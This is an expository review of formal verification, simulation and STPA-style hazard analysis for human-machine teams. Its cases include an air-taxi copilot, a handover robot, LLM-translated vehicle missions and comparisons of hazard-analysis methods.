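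P, C ⊢ T and K ⊨ C

where ⊨ means "satisfies". The team-level proof covers only the left-hand part. K doesn't appear there, so the proof would succeed even if nobody had written the copilot, and no error in the software could make it fail.

The pilot's contract needs similar support, but a pilot's actual behavior can't be translated into nuXmv. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest testing the contract with people in a simulator and enforcing parts of it through the display. For example, the display could grey out the option to abort a landing when the aircraft isn't landing.

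Even the right-hand part was approximate. The researchers had designed the software and the team model in parallel, and several requirements in the team model had no exact counterpart in the software, which did not represent a recommended sensor. The two tools also use different logics, and referring to a variable's previous value is awkward in nuXmv. The researchers therefore checked the closest equivalent of each requirement.

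### Nine errors

Bhattacharyya and colleagues list nine findings:

| Type | Error |
|---|---|
| Copilot design | The rules had no response to the pilot's agreement or disagreement, because other software handled it |
| Copilot design | The rules covered throttle settings below and above 0.9 but not exactly 0.9, and the throttle went past 1.0 |
| Copilot design | The rules had no response to the pilot's selection after an aborted landing |
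| Copilot design | The copilot didn't reset the "abort landing" setting after dealing with it |
| Copilot design | The copilot didn't check that the sensor it was switching to was reliable |
| Translation | The translator included an internal Soar variable that didn't belong in the model |
| Translation | The translator declared some variables as whole numbers although the rules used them as decimals |
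| Copilot requirement | Misplaced brackets affected the choice of the recommended sensor |
| Pilot "requirement" | The pilot selected a landing option one time step too late |

Only the five design errors were faults in the copilot's software. The translation errors were in the model of that software, so they could make the checks misleading even if the copilot had no faults. The two requirement errors were in the contracts.

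The researchers found these errors by alternating between verification and simulation, but they don't say which of the two revealed each one. Some were easy for a model checker to catch. For example, the researchers checked that the throttle never exceeds 1.0, a property that fails if the rules mishandle a setting of exactly 0.9.

The nuXmv model also left out the Java program that connected the copilot to the flight simulator. Commands took time to pass through this program, and the copilot repeated them because it hadn't yet detected any effect. The researchers fixed this by storing a copy of each command until it took effect.

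To make the model realistic, nuXmv used a template of the aircraft's behavior taken from the flight simulator. Without it, the checker returned counterexamples in which the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle, or the sensors went wrong but recovered before the copilot had diagnosed the problem. The full-throttle case is unrealistic, but a real GPS receiver could recover quickly as the aircraft leaves the shadow of a building. A template that excludes such quick recoveries would hide a situation the copilot may have to handle.

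### The sensor that the copilot did not check

The missing sensor check shows how a system can pass verification and still break its contract. In the team model, a sensor is reliable if the position it reports is close enough to that of at least one other sensor. So if the GPS disagrees with both the lidar and the inertial sensor, either those two agree with each other and are both reliable, or all three disagree and none is reliable.

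If the other two agree, the missing check does no harm, because either replacement is reliable. But suppose, with invented numbers, that the three positions are 200 metres apart and the limit for agreement is 50 metres. The copilot reports that the GPS is unreliable, and the pilot agrees. Under the contract, the copilot keeps using the GPS because it has no more reliable source. The copilot as built could switch to the lidar, and the pilot might then trust a position that is just as doubtful.

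The corresponding nuXmv property was that the copilot doesn't change sensors until one is faulty and the pilot agrees. The switch to the lidar satisfies this property and also the team property that allows the aircraft to use an unreliable sensor if no reliable one was available at the previous step. The switch breaks only the copilot's contract, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues noticed the problem while matching that contract to the nuXmv model.

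The check passed because the property translated into nuXmv was weaker than the contract, omitting the condition that another reliable sensor is available. If the researchers had translated the whole contract, the checker could have returned this case as a counterexample.

### A wrong type that made false properties pass

Soar programmers don't have to declare whether a variable is a whole number, a decimal or a word, but a nuXmv model must include this information. The translator inferred each variable's type from how the rules used it, and got some types wrong. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report, for example, that the wrong declaration for the air brake variable made properties pass that should have failed.

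They don't explain how, but it could happen if the model declares the air brake as a whole number and a rule sets it to 0.5. No next state can meet both conditions, so the run can't continue. If every run gets stuck, the model has no complete runs, and any claim about "every run" passes, just as any property followed from the contradictory microwave oven contracts.

Queries about whether the aircraft can reach some state might not reveal the problem either. One such query in the study, that the altitude eventually exceeds 10,000, was written as a claim about every run, so it would also pass if the model had no runs. A better test is to check both a property φ and its negation, ¬φ. Any single run satisfies exactly one of them, so if both are proved for every run, the model has no runs. The researchers instead became suspicious because some properties were proved immediately.

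### Building the software from the model

The most direct remedy is to develop the model and the software together. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend building the copilot from the interface and requirements in the verified team model, and updating the model and the copilot together when either changes.

Engineers already do something similar for some software by generating code from a design model. Cofer, Whalen and Miller describe a project whose product engineers came to check the model's properties with analysis tools after every design change. The project team found and corrected 98 errors in the early models, which improved the generated code.

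But generating code from the model also copies the model's mistakes into the software, so comparing the two won't reveal them. In the air taxi study, code generated from the team model would probably have included the missing sensor check, but it would also have included the misplaced brackets. Engineers who generate code therefore still need a check that isn't based on the same model.

### Comparing a proof with trials on a real robot

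*An Assurance-based Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western et al., 2016) proposes corroborative verification, in which engineers check the same requirement by formal verification, simulation and experiments with people. If the results differ, the engineers look for the reason and correct whatever was wrong.

One example is BERT 2, a humanoid robot that picks up an object and hands it to a person. The robot should let go only if its sensors show that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. One requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed, which the researchers considered suitable for a factory. Another required at least 60%, for a research laboratory.

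At first, the results were far apart:

- The formal model gave a success rate of almost exactly 100%.
- The simulation succeeded in 80 of 100 runs, mainly because the simulated robot kept dropping the object.
- Ten volunteers, who had practised beforehand, completed 88 of 100 handovers with the real robot.

The formal model met the 95% requirement, but the real robot did not. In the trials, the robot lost its grip twice, and it failed to detect the person's pull seven times and their hand position three times.

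The researchers put the measured sensor error rates into the formal model, but the result hardly changed. The model let each sensor take readings repeatedly until one was correct, whereas the measured rates were for a whole handover. They corrected this and then added the missing failures one at a time:

| Version of the formal model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Rough estimates of sensor errors | 99.9995% |
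| Measured sensor error rates | 99.9995% |
| One reading per sensor in each handover | 90.0% |
| Grip failures added | 88.2% |
| Software crashes added | 88.0% |

The final figure is the product of the chances that each thing goes right:

(1 − 7/98) × (1 − 3/98) × (1 − 2/100) × (1 − 1/500) ≈ 0.880

The researchers also adjusted the simulation until its failure rates resembled those in the trials. The adjusted simulation succeeded in 439 of 500 runs (87.8%).

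The researchers fitted both models to the same 100 trials, so this close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If those trials were independent, 88 successes are compatible with a true rate of about 80% to 93%. This range is enough to conclude that the robot misses the 95% target in this setting, but not that its true rate is 88%.

The disagreements were more informative than the final agreement because they revealed the grip failures and the mistake about repeated readings. The larger simulation also exposed a crash that neither the formal model nor the trials had shown. In one of the 500 runs, the control software couldn't reach the program that plans the arm's movements, and it had no way to handle the error. If the real robot crashes at that rate, there is about an 82% chance that the crash won't occur in 100 trials.

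Comparing simulation and trial results only helps if both measure the same thing. Another requirement was that the robot hands over the object whenever the person is ready. It held in all 446 simulated cases but in only 88 of 98 trials. The simulation counted a person as ready when the robot's sensors gave the right readings, so a sensor error could never break the requirement. In the trials, the researchers judged readiness from observation and video recordings.

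*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2025) applies the corroborative approach to a group of robots working in a public cloakroom, again with formal verification, simulation and real robots.

### Simulating the incident on Tarom flight 381

Simulation can also find problems that are hard to represent in a model checker. In September 1994, an Airbus A310 operated by the Romanian airline Tarom was approaching Paris Orly in good weather when it suddenly climbed steeply and stalled, according to *Incident to the Airbus A310 registered YR-LCA operated by Tarom*, a summary by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA). The crew regained control and landed. A change in the flap setting had activated the automatic speed protection, and the crew had trouble understanding why the autothrottle was increasing thrust.

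In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) combined the two methods to study this incident. They found that model checking alone has difficulty with such systems. One likely reason is that the surprise depends on speed, thrust and pitch, which vary continuously, and model checkers can usually handle such variables only in simplified form. In a longer paper, *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Human Performance Simulation* (2014), they reported that both methods found the surprise from the Tarom flight and that the simulation also found others involving the same speed protection.

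The extra findings suggest that simulation is worth running even after a model checker has found a known problem. However, the analysts knew about the incident beforehand, as in Rushby's earlier case studies.

### A copilot that learns from its pilot

Software that learns during use can come to differ from the version that engineers verified, even if nobody edits the code. Davis, in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, describes how the air taxi project later had the copilot learn how early the pilot wanted warnings about a doubtful sensor. The team proved each requirement again for the new version.

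A proof can still hold after the software learns if engineers limit what it may learn. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* sorts sensor errors into four ranges. The software copilot must never warn about errors in the normal range and must always warn about those in the safety range. It can learn the pilot's preferences only in the two ranges between these. If it respects these limits, the two fixed requirements hold whatever it learns.

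A proof about the outer ranges doesn't show that the copilot has learned the right preferences in the middle, and the paper's results are hard to interpret. Its table of pilot preferences lists "do not warn" for small errors in the inertial sensor, but the learned score for warning about them was 0.95, which the paper describes as confidence that the copilot should warn. The paper concludes that the learning succeeded but doesn't explain this difference.

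### Commands translated by a language model

Language models introduce another translation that can go wrong. In *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Choi, Pant and colleagues, 2026), an operator gives a vehicle its mission in ordinary English. A language model translates the command into signal temporal logic, which can express time limits and conditions on quantities such as position. Before a planner calculates a route, a filter checks whether the vehicle can carry out the mission.

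The filter splits the formula into simpler parts, φ₁, φ₂ and so on. For each part, it calculates the set R(φᵢ) of starting states from which the vehicle can satisfy that part despite disturbances within set limits. It accepts the mission if the vehicle's actual starting state, x₀, is in every set:

x₀ ∈ R(φ₁) ∩ R(φ₂) ∩ …

If one part is impossible, the filter identifies it, and the language model explains the problem to the operator.

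In one test, a school bus had to visit three stops between 8:30 and 9:00, but a school zone closed from 8:00 to 9:00 blocked the way to the third. ChatGPT-4o judged the mission feasible, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 judged it potentially feasible. The filter correctly rejected the mission with all three models.

However, the filter can accept an impossible mission because, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge, the parts may be feasible separately but not together. For example, a drone might be able to reach either of two landing pads within 30 seconds but not both. The planner should then fail to find a route, so the main drawback is probably a later and less helpful error message.

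The filter can also reject a mission that is possible. Depending on the setting, it may replace "don't enter this area before reaching the goal" with "never enter this area, and reach the goal". Any route that satisfies the new version also satisfies the old one, but a mission that has to enter the area after reaching the goal will fail the check.

A more serious limitation is that a feasible mission may not be the one the operator asked for. If the language model leaves out a stop, the mission becomes easier and is more likely to pass. ChatGPT-4o made translation errors in the school bus test. It banned the bus from a construction zone for the first 26 time steps, although construction wouldn't begin until the next day. It also gave an obstacle smaller dimensions than the prompt did. A planner that relied on those dimensions could choose a route through the real obstacle.

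These models are no longer current, and newer ones may translate more accurately. But the filter would still check only whether the vehicle can do what the formula requires, based on the map and the model of the vehicle's motion. It wouldn't check whether those are accurate or whether the formula matches the command. The operator could catch some errors by reading a plain-English version of the formula before the vehicle sets off.

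### Updating a proof after a change

Engineers also change systems after verification, and each change can mean that the old proof no longer applies. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the proof and the safety argument up to date throughout a system's life. Its example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation, slowing down at a warning level and stopping at a critical level.

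The proposal has three phases:

- During design, software reruns the verification and rebuilds the safety argument whenever an engineer saves the file of properties.
- During operation, monitors would reopen a claim if one of its assumptions turned out to be false or if confidence in it fell below a set threshold.
- After an update, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They would then decide which to check again first, based on cost and importance for safety.

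So far, the researchers have built only the design phase, and engineers still have to do parts of it by hand, such as adding the labels that would link claims to monitors. The automatic update also depends on someone changing the right file. If a technician installs new software on the robot and nobody updates the formal model, rerunning the verification will produce the old result again.

Automatic updates can also preserve a mistake in a property. The paper describes one property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers the robot's cautious mode. In the notation used, the formula is

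P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 ∧ sw = 1)]

The formula means that, with probability 1, at some moment the radiation is at the warning level and the robot is in cautious mode. A robot that responded to the first warning and ignored the second would satisfy the formula. The software would repeat this check after every change to the file and update the safety argument with the result, but it wouldn't detect that the formula is weaker than its description.

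Abeywickrama and colleagues leave components that learn to future work. The air taxi's copilot could change after every answer from the pilot, too often for engineers to review the safety argument each time. For such a system, it makes more sense to prove the fixed limits on learning once and repeat the proof only when someone changes those limits or the software that enforces them.

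## Does hazard analysis make the design model adequate?

Keeping a proof up to date doesn't help if the design model was inadequate to begin with. Sun and Fleming want engineers to derive the model by hazard analysis, using STPA+, and then verify it with MBSA. They conclude that the two methods together provide "a strong and comprehensive argument" for the safety of systems that combine people and machines. That conclusion depends on four premises:

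1. The designers know which hazards to avoid.
2. The types of unsafe scenario in STPA+ cover every way a hazard can arise without a component failure.
3. Analysts apply the method correctly.
4. MBSA covers the hazards that do involve a component failure.

The 2022 paper doesn't test any of these. It illustrates STPA+ with short examples, mainly the merging car and the air taxi, and reports no trial on a full system and no comparison with another method. Its boldest claim is that if a controller is built from the reference architecture, every dangerous scenario that doesn't involve a component failure will be "automatically addressed". The paper doesn't describe the architecture's 45 sub-decisions in detail, so readers can't check the claim.

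### Where the hazards come from

Like MBSA, STPA+ starts from a hazard that somebody has already identified. Sun, Gautham and colleagues, including Fleming, explain in *Characterizing the Identity of Model-based Safety Assessment* (2022) that finding hazards is exploratory work that depends on experts' knowledge. A model can help experts record hazards and trace them between levels of detail, but it doesn't supply the hazards. Together, the two papers imply that a team using STPA+ and MBSA still needs another way to find its hazards.

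Ordinary STPA fills part of this gap, since its first step is to name the losses and hazards. But if the analysts omit a hazard at that step, the design may never account for it. Suppose the only hazard listed for the invented car is that it moves with no one in control. A team could follow STPA+ correctly and still design the car that brakes to a stop in a motorway lane.

Analysts can also draw the system's boundary too narrowly. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (Harrington, 2025), an MIT master's thesis, describes a nurse in Tennessee who gave a patient vecuronium instead of Versed in 2017, and the patient died. The hospital's medicine cabinet had undergone a hazard analysis, and the nurse had years of training. But nobody had looked as carefully at the conditions in which the nurse used the cabinet, which included a severe staff shortage and a job that moved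 the nurse between departments.

### Whether the scenario types are exhaustive

Sun and Fleming give examples of their five types of unsafe decision (no decision, previously safe, unsafe timing, time coupling and wrong math) but don't argue that there are only five.

We can try to supply the argument. A controller either makes a decision or doesn't. If it does, the decision comes in time or too late. A decision that comes in time is wrong from the start, right at first and wrong later, or right throughout. These cases cover every possibility. However, only time coupling and wrong math describe decisions that are wrong from the start, and a decision can also be wrong from the start because the controller believes something false.

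The driver of the five-state car, for example, lets go of the wheel after a button press that has turned the automation on but not engaged it. The decision wasn't late, and it followed correctly from the manual. An analyst could interpret "wrong math" broadly enough to include it, but Sun and Fleming leave wrong math out of the reference architecture. The analyst might catch the problem through Method 2's assumptions about people, if they think to write down what drivers believe.

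A more systematic procedure can help with this kind of omission. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, observes that analysts had been applying STPA without a rigorous procedure, and defines a formal mathematical structure for STPA. The analyst first looks for states in which giving a command is hazardous, then for states in which not giving it is. Thomas turns the results into formal requirements and introduces ways to automate the work and to detect conflicts between safety requirements and other requirements.

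Thomas's example is an automated door controller. Here is an invented version for the command "open the doors" on a train, with three yes-or-no variables and therefore eight possible contexts:

| Is the train moving? | Is it at a platform? | Is there an emergency on board? | Is opening the doors hazardous? | Is leaving them shut hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Either | Yes | Yes | Yes |
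| No | Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | No | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table covers all eight contexts, because the two rows for a moving train each cover two contexts. It also shows that in some emergencies both choices are hazardous, so the designers need a third option, such as stopping the train first. But the table doesn't include which side the platform is on. It shows opening the doors at a platform with no emergency as safe, although passengers could fall onto the track if the doors open on the wrong side. The analysis is complete for the variables in the table, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that the table includes every relevant variable.

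Adding variables also makes the number of contexts grow exponentially, as the number of states does in model checking. Harel (2026), in *STPD*, makes this growth a central criticism of STPA. Software can help, and analysts can merge rows as in the table, so the growth isn't a decisive objection to using STPA. It is a stronger reason to doubt claims that someone has examined every case.

Harel's other main criticism is that STPA assumes engineers can identify most hazardous scenarios at design time, even though people, AI components and working conditions change later. One of Harel's examples is a 2001 incident near Kandahar in which somebody replaced the battery in a GPS unit. The unit reset, and its stored position changed from a Taliban target's to its own. An analyst would probably have found this hazard, but only if their table included the variable "the unit has restarted since the user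 entered the target".

Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, partly answers the point about change by proposing that STPA results be used throughout a system's life to monitor whether safety is getting worse. Harel goes further with an extension of STPA in which engineers define a limited number of operating scenarios, and the system checks while running that all its parts are following the same one. If it can't tell which scenario applies, it switches to a safe mode. This could limit the effects of some events that nobody predicted, but engineers still have to define the scenarios in advance, and an aircraft in flight may have no mode that is safe in every situation.

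### Comparisons with fault trees and other methods

The usual argument for STPA is that older methods miss more. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with an unwanted event and works down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. For example, a hot-water tank bursts if its relief valve fails to open and the heating controls also fail. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst instead starts with each way a component can fail and works out the consequences.

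Thomas shows that real fault trees have left out important events. One tree for an aircraft collision-avoidance system omitted the possibility that the air traffic controller doesn't notice a displayed alert. Thomas blames such omissions on having no systematic way to find causes and no rule for when to stop looking. These good criticisms don't show how much STPA would miss.

Leveson compared STPA with a fault tree that the research organisation MITRE had built for TCAS. Leveson considered the fault tree to be of high quality and still judged the STPA analysis "more comprehensive and complete". But Leveson invented STPA, and an analyst with that much expertise may find more than an ordinary team would with either method.

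Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, tested fault trees, FMEA and STPA with 21 students in three groups of seven. Most of the students had little experience of safety analysis. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time (train doors, anti-lock brakes and TCAS). They had two hours of training in each method and two hours to write a list of software safety requirements.

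| Average of three group reports | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements reported ("recall") | 23.1% | 32.6% | 44.3% |
| Share of the types of requirement ("coverage") | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA had statistically significantly higher recall than both other methods. It took the longest, but the STPA groups still had the highest recall per minute. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

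The recall figures need care because the total came from the students' own reports, and nobody had a complete list of the requirements for a safe system. The three shares also add up to exactly 100%, which is possible only if no two methods found the same requirement or if the total counted repeats. In the first case, the STPA groups missed more than half of the requirements that students are known to have found. In the second, 44.3% is only STPA's share of a combined list, and STPA's recall is unknown.

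A benchmark analysis gives a firmer standard. McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023), in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, compared STPA with three other methods that analyse whole systems. Four analysts each applied one method to a hypothetical workplace. The STPA analyst found the largest share of the benchmark's risks and had the second-lowest rate of false alarms. With only one analyst per method, however, STPA's result may reflect the analyst's skill rather than the method. Some false alarms may also be real risks that the benchmark omits.

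Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues did not find this advantage in mining. For *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, they ran three one-day workshops in 2021 on driverless trucks, automated underground mining and a remotely controlled coal plant. Eight or nine people from the industry attended each workshop and tried four methods, including STPA and a version of FMEA. Participants identified similar information with all four methods, and the researchers concluded that no method was effective alone. Participants liked STPA's control diagram because it clarified how people and machines interact.

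This result contradicts the student experiment less than it seems to. Each workshop spent about 75 minutes on each method, and STPA always came last, after the same people had spent most of the day discussing the same system. They could easily have carried ideas from one method to the next. Still, the results suggest that an experienced group using a simpler method may find much of what it would find with STPA.

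### How much depends on the analyst

Even a good method can give poor results in practice. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* tested a related method, Net-HARMS, against an expert analysis. Individual participants performed poorly, but the results improved significantly when the researchers pooled their analyses. When people applied STPA and two other methods on two occasions, they identified the most risks with STPA, but its reliability and validity were only weak to moderate.

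Hazards that involve people may be especially easy to miss. Harrington argues that being human has not proved enough for engineers to spot flaws in how people and machines work together, though they often think it is. Few engineers have relevant training, and only 15 US universities offer an undergraduate degree in human factors registered with the field's professional society.

Harrington's remedy is a set of prompts, based on research into human behaviour, that help STPA analysts think of scenarios. The thesis demonstrates them in a case study of over-the-counter medical tests. A case study can show that the prompts lead to useful scenarios, but to measure how much untrained analysts miss, researchers would need to compare people who have the prompts with similar people who don't.

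This is a reason to doubt that a team using STPA+ can derive an adequate model just by following the three methods. An analyst still has to think of the crosswind, the false belief or the side the platform is on. A template reminds analysts to look for such things, but different analysts may still find different ones.

### Failures that MBSA may not cover

STPA+ leaves component failures to MBSA. Sun and colleagues define the core of MBSA narrowly, as describing component faults, choosing a modelling language, building the safety model and analysing it. They leave describing human error out of the core because many well-known MBSA approaches don't say how to do it. Their definition is a minimum, and they encourage researchers to add to it.

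Both methods can therefore miss an operator's slip. In the radiation machine that resembles the Therac-25, the operator pressed the wrong key and then corrected the mistake. No component failed, so the case is outside the core of MBSA. It also doesn't clearly fit any of the four scenario types that the STPA+ reference architecture addresses. A careful team could include such slips in either analysis, but neither method requires it.

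MBSA may also miss some component failures. Sun and colleagues note that researchers have paid less attention to faults that a component causes in a neighbour it shouldn't affect, such as when an engine bursts or a device emits electromagnetic interference. Shefa and Topcu (2025), in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*, give the example of a power grid. When one substation shuts down, its load shifts to others, which may overload and fail even though engineers designed them to work independently. An analyst who models only the intended connections could miss these failures.

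Other accidents combine a fault with a design error. In 2008, a faulty sensor unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent brief false readings of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The aircraft pitched down abruptly, and 53 people went to hospital, 12 of them with serious injuries. In *Identify Safety Issues in Integration of Complex Digital Systems*, a report for the FAA, Wilkinson, Hall and colleagues (2020) suggest that the accident may also reflect a design error, because the flight-control system didn't adequately check whether the readings were reasonable.

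MBSA could find this hazard if the engineers included brief false readings among the sensor's faults. If they included only faults in which the sensor goes silent or sticks at one value, the check could pass despite the hazard. The analysis covers only the faults that someone included, so this premise has the same weakness as the one about scenario types.

Wilkinson and colleagues propose adding a third step to STPA, in which designers refine the system's architecture using established design principles to avoid repeating known errors. They explored the idea in several small experiments and say it shows great promise. Like the reference architecture in STPA+, it could pass on expert knowledge to teams that lack it, but it can't cover errors that experts haven't yet recognised.

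### Finding more hazards and finding all of them

The comparisons moderately support the claim that STPA finds more hazards than fault trees or FMEA, at least for inexperienced analysts working on software. Comprehensive assurance requires much stronger evidence that the analysis leaves out no hazard that matters. A method that misses a third of the hazards would still do better in every comparison if the other methods missed half.

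Researchers seldom check this kind of claim, even when they publish models for safety analysis. *The State of the Practice in Validation of Model-Based Safety Analysis* (2021) examined 151 *Safety Science* articles published between 2010 and 2019. It found no relationship between how often researchers considered validation and their country, their industry, the type of model or the stage of the system's life. Some of these groups had so few articles that the study could have missed a real difference, but no field stood out as an example for the others to follow.

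One direct test is to plant known errors in a design and see how many the analysts find. If researchers plant S errors, and the analysts find s of them along with n genuine ones, an estimate of the total number of genuine errors is

N ≈ n × S / s

Suppose researchers plant 20 errors, and the analysts find 15 of them and 30 genuine ones. If the analysts found the same three-quarters share of the genuine errors, there are about 40 in total and about 10 remain. This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as genuine ones, which is doubtful because researchers can plant only errors they have thought of. Even if a team finds all 20 planted errors, we can be 95% confident only that its chance of finding such an error is above about 86%.

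Another test is to have two teams look for hazards separately. If one finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together the teams have found 50, so about 10 are missing. This estimate will be too low if some hazards are hard for everyone to find, which is likely when the teams have the same training. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's averages can't be used for this estimate because they don't include how many requirements the methods had in common.

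STPA+ needs a different test when a team uses it to create a new design, since there is no earlier design in which to plant errors. Researchers could give several teams the same task, with some using STPA+ and others using ordinary STPA. Each team would write a design model and prove its safety properties. The researchers would then test the proved designs in a simulator, using dangerous situations the teams hadn't seen. Every accident would reveal either an undetected design error or a difference between the model and the simulator. The researchers could then compare the two groups' results.

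Past accidents would be a good source of situations for the simulator, because nobody has to invent them. Researchers could use the Qantas sensor readings to test how a team divides work between STPA+ and MBSA, and the Kandahar battery to test how the team chooses variables. They would have to disguise the cases or exclude anyone who recognised them.
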